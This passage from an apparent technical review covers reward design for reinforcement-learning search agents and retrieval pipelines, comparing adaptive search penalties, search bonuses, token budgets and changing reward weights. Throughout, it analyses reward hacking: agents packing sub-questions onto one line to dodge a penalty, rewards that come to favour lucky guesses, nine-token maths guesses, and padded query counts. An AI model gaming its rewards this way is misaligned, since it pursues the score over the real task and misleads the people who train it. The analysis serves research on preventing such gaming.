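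When Urgun and Gungor gave the chef at the pot all the credit for adding ingredients, without changing the team's total, the average score fell by 67.7 points, to 0.4. The supplier stopped passing ingredients across, so useful ingredient placements fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode. The same could happen in a pipeline that rewards one component for work that depends on another, although MMOA-RAG reduces this risk by giving every component the full F1 score.

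Urgun and Gungor then trained new chefs five times with the final reward. The average score was 87.2, compared with 37.3 when the same language model designed a reward without the gap measurements. A hand-written reward scored 65.6, but results varied so much between runs that the difference between 65.6 and 87.2 could be due to chance. In a second kitchen layout, the measurements made little difference, with scores of 380.4 and 372.1. Urgun and Gungor ran each reward search only once, so another search might have produced a better or worse reward.

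A similar test would be easy to run on MMOA-RAG's cap, because the penalty depends only on the text of the rewrite. The designer could write the six composer questions on six lines, then join them in pairs on three lines, and give both versions to the program that computes the penalty. If it counts lines, the six-line version gets −0.5 and the three-line version gets 0. Measuring the effect on F1 would require running the rest of the pipeline. The designer can only test for tricks they have already thought of, so reading outputs is still necessary to find unexpected ones.

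## Penalties that depend on correctness, difficulty or stage of training

MMOA-RAG allows up to four sub-questions per question. This cap is too loose for a question about the capital of France, which a language model can answer without searching, and too tight for the earlier question about six little-known composers, which takes six searches. Several recent designs therefore make the penalty depend on the question, on whether the answer was right, or on how far training has progressed.

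Researchers have tested these designs mostly on search agents, which are language models that reason, write a search query, read the results, and repeat these steps until they answer. The search agents discussed here are all single models, so none of their results come from a jointly trained pipeline.

### How SAAS decides which searches to penalize

Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAAS*, first trained an agent on answer quality alone. Runs without a search had almost disappeared by step 50, and eventually about half of all searches came after the agent already had enough evidence. They then tried a fixed penalty for searching. Accuracy was lower than with no penalty, and training collapsed around step 250 as the number of searches dropped sharply. They show these results only in a plot and don't give the size of the penalty, so a smaller one might have worked.

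A fixed penalty also ignores what the model learns along the way. The share of questions the agent could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. SAAS therefore uses the current model to test how much searching each question needs:

1. The model attempts the question eight times, four times with search switched off and four times with it on.
2. If at least two of the attempts without search are correct, the question counts as needing no search, and every search costs 0.05.
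3. If none of the attempts without search is correct but at least one with search is, the question counts as needing search. The program finds the fewest searches in any correct attempt and charges 0.05 for each search beyond that number.
4. In all other cases the need is unclear, and searches are free.

The program subtracts these penalties only from answers with an F1 of exactly 1, so a wrong answer after three searches scores 0, the same as an immediate wrong guess. If the program penalized wrong answers too, the answer after three searches could score −0.15, and training would discourage searching before the agent had learned to use the results.

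Near the threshold, the gate can score a slightly wrong answer above a perfect one. On a question that needs no search, a perfect answer after five searches (the maximum) scores 0.75, but "Frank Wright" keeps its full F1 of 0.8 when the correct answer is "Frank Lloyd Wright". This probably matters little, because a perfect answer with three searches or fewer scores higher than both.

Tang and colleagues compared SAAS with training on F1 alone, using GPT-4 to judge the answers. These are averages over seven question-answering datasets:

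| Model | Accuracy, no penalty | Accuracy, SAAS | Searches, no penalty | Searches, SAAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.5% | 45.8% | 2.26 | 1.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.2% | 48.7% | 2.94 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.6% | 52.8% | 2.21 | 1.25 |

Accuracy fell more on hard questions than the averages show. With the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of mostly single-fact questions, stayed at 74% while searches fell from 2.26 to 0.56. On HotpotQA, where questions combine several facts, accuracy fell from 57.6% to 53.6%. On 2WikiMultihopQA, it fell from 49.2% to 45.9% as searches dropped from 3.86 to 1.18. Even this adaptive penalty seems to have removed some useful searches, and the agent still searched on 45.9% of the questions it could have answered from memory.

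### Comparing each attempt with the cheapest success

Lan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *LightSearcher*, don't sort questions into classes. For each training question, their program records the fewest searches in any attempt so far that reached an F1 of 0.8. An answer that reaches 0.8 then gets

reward = 0.5 × F1 + 0.5 × e^(−0.75 × searches above the record)

An answer below 0.8 gets only the first part.

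Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SlimSearcher*, compare each attempt with the others at the same question in the current batch. Wrong answers get 0. If a correct attempt makes C tool calls and the cheapest correct attempt makes C_min, the program multiplies its reward by

2 / (1 + e^d), where d = (C − C_min) / C_min

A second factor of the same form compares the number of tokens. Since d is a proportion, going from ten calls to twenty is penalized as much as going from one to two.

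The table shows the reward each design gives a perfect answer when the successful attempt with the fewest searches used two. The last row shows the reward for a two-search answer when another attempt succeeded without searching. The SAAS figures are for a question that counts as needing search, and the SlimSearcher figures leave out the token factor.

| Searches | SAAS | LightSearcher | SlimSearcher |
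|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| 2, cheapest success took none | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.00 |

Both papers tested their systems with and without the adaptive term:

| Test | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Calls without | Calls with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightSearcher, reward only, HotpotQA | 63.1% | 58.1% | 2.16 | 1.03 |
| LightSearcher with written advice, HotpotQA | 65.3% | 64.2% | 2.06 | 1.62 |
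| SlimSearcher, XBench-DeepSearch | 78.0% | 77.0% | 15.5 | 10.9 |
| SlimSearcher, BrowseComp | 33.9% | 32.8% | 74.1 | 47.2 |
| SlimSearcher, GAIA | 64.1% | 69.9% | 25.4 | 20.1 |
| SlimSearcher, Humanity's Last Exam | 28.3% | 27.8% | 31.1 | 19.5 |

A language model produces the written advice by comparing good and bad attempts during training. The program adds these guidelines to the agent's prompt, along with a successful example. Without the advice, LightSearcher's reward halved the number of searches but lowered accuracy by 5 points. With it, the reward cut searches by about a fifth and accuracy fell by only 1 point, which could be chance on a test of 1,000 questions. The advice therefore seems to have protected accuracy more than the reward formula did.

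SlimSearcher reduced calls by 21% to 37%. Accuracy fell by about a point or less on three benchmarks and rose by almost 6 points on GAIA. The method depended on rewarding only correct answers. Without that condition, the agent made 0.07 calls per question on GAIA and answered 13.6% correctly.

Neither paper includes a controlled comparison with a uniform penalty, though Lan and colleagues plot results for OTC-GRPO, an earlier method that penalizes tool use. OTC-GRPO made fewer tool calls than LightSearcher but was less accurate.

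### When the reference point is wrong

These designs all treat a correct answer as evidence that the model searched enough, so lucky guesses can cause errors. A model that guesses at random on a yes-or-no question has an 11 in 16 chance of being right in at least two of four attempts. SAAS would then usually classify the question as needing no search, even though the model was only guessing.

LightSearcher's record can only fall, so one lucky guess permanently lowers the reward for searching. Lan and colleagues trained for ten passes over the data with twelve attempts per question in each pass, or 120 attempts per question in total. If every attempt is a guess made without searching, and each guess has a 2% chance of being right, the chance of at least one correct guess is 91%. After a correct guess, a perfect answer that took two searches earns only 0.61. If two searches lead to a perfect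 answer 90% of the time, they earn 0.55 on average. Later guesses that are right 60% of the time earn 0.60 on average, so the reward favours guessing.

SlimSearcher's formula has the most serious version of this problem. Xie and colleagues add a tiny constant to C_min to avoid dividing by zero, so when C_min is 0, d is enormous for any attempt that used a tool, and that attempt's reward is practically 0. Suppose that in a group of eight, one attempt guesses correctly without searching, five find the answer by searching and two are wrong. Under GRPO, the guess gets an advantage of +2.65, and the five good searches get −0.38, the same as the wrong answers. The paper doesn't discuss this case. It may be rare on hard web-research questions, and a designer could prevent the near-zero rewards by using C_min + 1 as the divisor.

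It is unclear whether a stricter standard for the reference point helps. Tang and colleagues varied how many of the four attempts without search had to succeed before SAAS treated a question as needing no search. Average accuracy was 43.1% with a threshold of one, 45.8% with two, 43.7% with three and 43.0% with four. A higher threshold should lead to fewer penalties, so accuracy should have moved towards the 46.5% reached by training without penalties. Instead, it fell when the threshold rose above two, which suggests that differences of two or three points between these runs may be noise.

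Deliberately manipulating the reference point looks harder. A model could escape SAAS's penalty by failing whenever search is off, but those attempts have their own accuracy reward, which discourages failure. Unnecessary calls are more likely to go unpenalized when every attempt makes them. If every correct attempt in a SlimSearcher group makes the same twenty calls, none of them loses any reward. A model could also pack two lookups into one query, just as MMOA-RAG's rewriter could join two sub-questions on one line.

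The number of searches on failed questions can show whether an agent gives up too soon. On three of four datasets, LightSearcher searched more on questions it got wrong than on those it got right. On MuSiQue, the hardest dataset, it searched less on questions it got wrong (an average of 1.26 times, against 1.34 on those it got right), while ReSearch, a comparable agent, searched more on those it got wrong (2.39 against 2.23). Lan and colleagues interpret LightSearcher's result as sensible restraint on questions the model can't answer, but the agent could equally have stopped before finding the evidence.

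In a pipeline, the reference point would also depend on the other components. If MMOA-RAG's generator could answer a question without the retrieved documents, a single vague sub-question would look sufficient, and the program would penalize the rewriter for writing useful sub-questions in other runs.

### Paying for more searching

Some designers add a bonus for searching instead. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging*, describe MultiSearch, an agent that can send up to three queries at once and then combines the results in notes. Its reward is F1, plus 0.1 if it averages more than two queries per step and another 0.1 if the reference answer appears in its notes.

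Both bonuses require an F1 above zero. This is a loose condition, and the wrong answer "Yankee Conference" would meet it with an F1 of 0.4. Even so, it made a large difference. These are average exact-match scores over seven datasets for a 3-billion-parameter model:

| Bonuses in training | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Both, only when F1 is above zero | 41.6 |
| Query bonus only, when F1 is above zero | 40.4 |
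| Neither | 39.7 |
| Both, whatever the answer | 36.4 |

Without the condition, the bonuses did more harm than good. Even with it, the query bonus alone added only 0.7 points. Its threshold suits this setup, because accuracy peaked at three queries per step and fell when more queries brought in repetitive or irrelevant passages. But the bonus depends only on the number of queries, so three rewordings of one query earn as much as three different queries.

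These scores come from training with GDPO, which standardizes each reward separately. When Liu and colleagues used plain GRPO, the query bonus rose quickly while the answer reward improved more slowly, and the average score was 38.4, lower than with GDPO and no bonuses.

Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LEXIHORIZON*, trained a 9-billion-parameter agent for searches where it may have to try many names and phrasings before the right page appears. A judge grades each answer at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and the answer reward is 0.9 times the grade. Each tool call adds 0.5% of the answer reward, up to 15% at 30 calls.

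A fully correct answer therefore earns 0.9 with no calls and up to 1.035 with 30 or more, before any penalties or upper limit. An answer one grade lower earns at most 0.776, so extra searching can't make up for a worse answer. The reward also subtracts up to 0.5 for repetitive text.

After training, accuracy rose from 51.1% to 59.8% on XBench, from 32.0% to 35.9% on WebWalkerQA and from 36.4% to 38.5% on BrowseComp-ZH. Nong and colleagues didn't train a version without the bonus, and other parts of the design affected how much the agent searched. With the same bonus, an agent that kept all its old search results in view averaged 29.5 calls, and one that kept only the latest five averaged 54.9. Halving the amount of text the agent could handle made its tool use fall sharply during training, despite the bonus.

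Whether to reward or penalize searching depends on the task and on what the model already does, which can change during training. SAAS's agent searched on practically every question, including those it could answer from memory, so a penalty made sense. The Qwen3 model that Xie and colleagues started with searched too little on BrowseComp, making 25.8 calls per question and answering 2.9% correctly. After it learned to imitate successful runs, it made 65.5 calls and answered 30.9% correctly. Reinforcement learning with the efficiency reward then reduced the calls to 47.2, while accuracy rose to 32.8%. A designer could check whether a model should search more or less by forcing one extra search on a sample of questions and measuring the change in accuracy.

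### Alternating between a budget and no budget

Training a model under a rigid token budget can also keep it from benefiting from a larger budget later. *Kimi K2.5* reports that models trained this way often cut their reasoning short on hard problems, even when they had more tokens to spend. The paper calls this length-overfitting but gives no measurements of it.

Their remedy, called Toggle, switches between two reward rules after a set number of updates:

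- In the budgeted phase, a correct answer earns its reward only if it stays within the problem's token budget. The budget doesn't apply to problems where the model's average accuracy is below a threshold.
- In the other phase, a correct answer earns its reward at any length up to the general maximum.

The budget for each problem is a chosen percentile of the lengths of correct answers at the start of training. Suppose five correct answers took 2,000, 3,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 9,000 tokens, and the designer chooses the median of 4,000. A correct answer of 6,000 tokens then earns 0 in the budgeted phase and 1 in the other phase. The median is less sensitive to one lucky short answer than the minimums used in SAAS, LightSearcher and SlimSearcher.

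In the budgeted phase, Toggle resembles the rule that rewarded only answers that were both correct and short, which led a maths model to make nine-token guesses. Toggle has more protection against such guessing because its budgets come from lengths that had already produced correct answers, and a problem's budget no longer applies if guessing pushes accuracy on it below the threshold.

The developers tested Toggle on an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, where it reduced output by 25 to 30% on average with a negligible effect on performance. Training with Toggle only on maths and programming also shortened answers on tests of science and general knowledge. However, the developers report no comparison with a constant budget and no test of the trained model under larger budgets. The results therefore support the token saving but don't show that Toggle prevents length-overfitting.

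Toggle also never updates its budgets, so they may become too loose as the model improves. SAAS's accuracy fell from 45.8% to 42.8% when Tang and colleagues fixed its question classes in advance using the untrained model.

### Adding a term late or removing it

SAAS trains on F1 alone until accuracy on held-out questions stops improving, then adds its penalty. For the 3-billion-parameter model, searches rose to about 2.0 per question in the first stage and fell below 1.0 in the second, while F1 dipped slightly and then held steady. When the penalty applied from the start, final accuracy was 40.9% instead of 45.8%. An agent that can't yet search well gains little from searching, so an early penalty can stop it from learning to search well.

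Annealing usually works in the other direction. The term is present from the start and its weight shrinks to zero, as with Kimi's bonuses for parallel work, so the model finishes training on the task reward alone. That reward discourages only habits that lower it, and even those can persist, as the nine-token maths answers did.

A habit is hard to unlearn once the model almost never does anything else. In groups of eight attempts, an alternative with a probability of 1% appears in 7.7% of groups, but one with a probability of 0.01% appears in fewer than one group in a thousand.

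Habits can also persist after other training aids are removed. Nong and colleagues trained a version of their agent that had to restart, up to three times, whenever an attempt reached 32,768 tokens. When they tested it without this rule, it still produced fewer extremely long responses than an agent trained without restarts. LightSearcher's written advice mattered less as training went on, and Lan and colleagues could leave it out of the final system. Both groups removed the aid only after training, so these results don't show whether the habits would survive further training on the task reward alone.

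Annealing suits a bonus that helps a model discover something the task itself will reward, such as delegating well. It suits a penalty on searches poorly, because searches still cost money after training and F1 doesn't include that cost. Within 50 steps of training on answer quality alone, Tang and colleagues' agent was searching before almost every answer. If a designer removed a search penalty and kept training, the number of searches would probably climb again.

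### Changing weights while reusing old data

Some learning algorithms store past experience and train on it many times, so the stored rewards go out of date if the weight of an auxiliary reward changes. Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using teams of small neural networks that play cooperative games. A language model turned instructions such as "avoid collisions" into weights for five shaping terms and could revise the weights during training. The teams learned from a store of up to 5,000 past episodes.

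In a game where agents have to spread out and cover a set of landmarks, teams succeeded 74.4% of the time without shaping. When the weights on the shaping terms changed freely during training, success fell to 15.2%. When the program smoothed those changes, success rose to 86.7%. All three figures are averages over five runs. The shaping terms were only about 5% as large as the game's own reward, so they didn't outweigh it.

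Keddouri and colleagues give several reasons for the collapse. One is that the team learns from a mixture of old and new objectives, because stored rewards aren't updated when the weights change. For example, if an action improves a feature by 0.2 while that feature's weight is 1, the program stores a shaping reward of 0.2. If the weight later rises to 4, the same action should earn 0.8, but the stored value is still 0.2. Another reason is that the terms of potential-based shaping stop cancelling. If a state has a potential of 5 when an agent enters it and 3 when the agent leaves, because the weights changed in between, then without discounting 2 points are left over.

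The damage depends on how well the team can do without shaping. In a food-gathering game, teams succeeded 0.1% of the time without shaping and 95.9% of the time with gradually changing weights. In a simple StarCraft battle that teams already won 98.8% of the time, unsmoothed changes only made the results more variable.

This problem affects language-model training less because PPO and GRPO mostly train on fresh outputs. MMOA-RAG, for example, discards its outputs after each update. But if the reward weights changed, its critic would still predict rewards under the old weights for a while. Systems that generate text and update the model at the same time can also have older outputs waiting in a queue. If Toggle changed phase during that wait, a long correct answer could enter training with a score from the wrong phase.

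A designer can avoid outdated scores by storing the answer score and each auxiliary reward separately, then computing their weighted sum with the current weights just before each update. This doesn't help a model keep up with an objective that changes too quickly, so it is still safer to change the weights gradually or hold them fixed for long stretches.
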